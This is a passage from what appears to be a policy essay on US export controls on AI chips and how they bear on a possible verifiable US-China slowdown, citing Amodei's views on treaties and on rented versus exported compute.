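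In 2025, Amodei expected little from international cooperation. He thought treaties might make AI 10% safer, which would be worth having, and that countries would do more only if they saw compelling evidence of a threat to all of them. If he is right, the controls do little to reduce the chance of a serious agreement, because Beijing would have refused one anyway. But if the incidents of 2026 have made both governments more worried, the controls could reduce that chance much more.

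The controls might also let Washington offer Chinese companies more access to American compute in exchange for a slowdown that both sides can verify. Rented chips would suit such a deal better than exported ones because, as Amodei told ChinaTalk, a supplier can cut off access to them instantly, while a country that has imported chips can keep training models on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security could grant licences under the November rule as part of an agreement, and refuse new ones if China broke the agreement.
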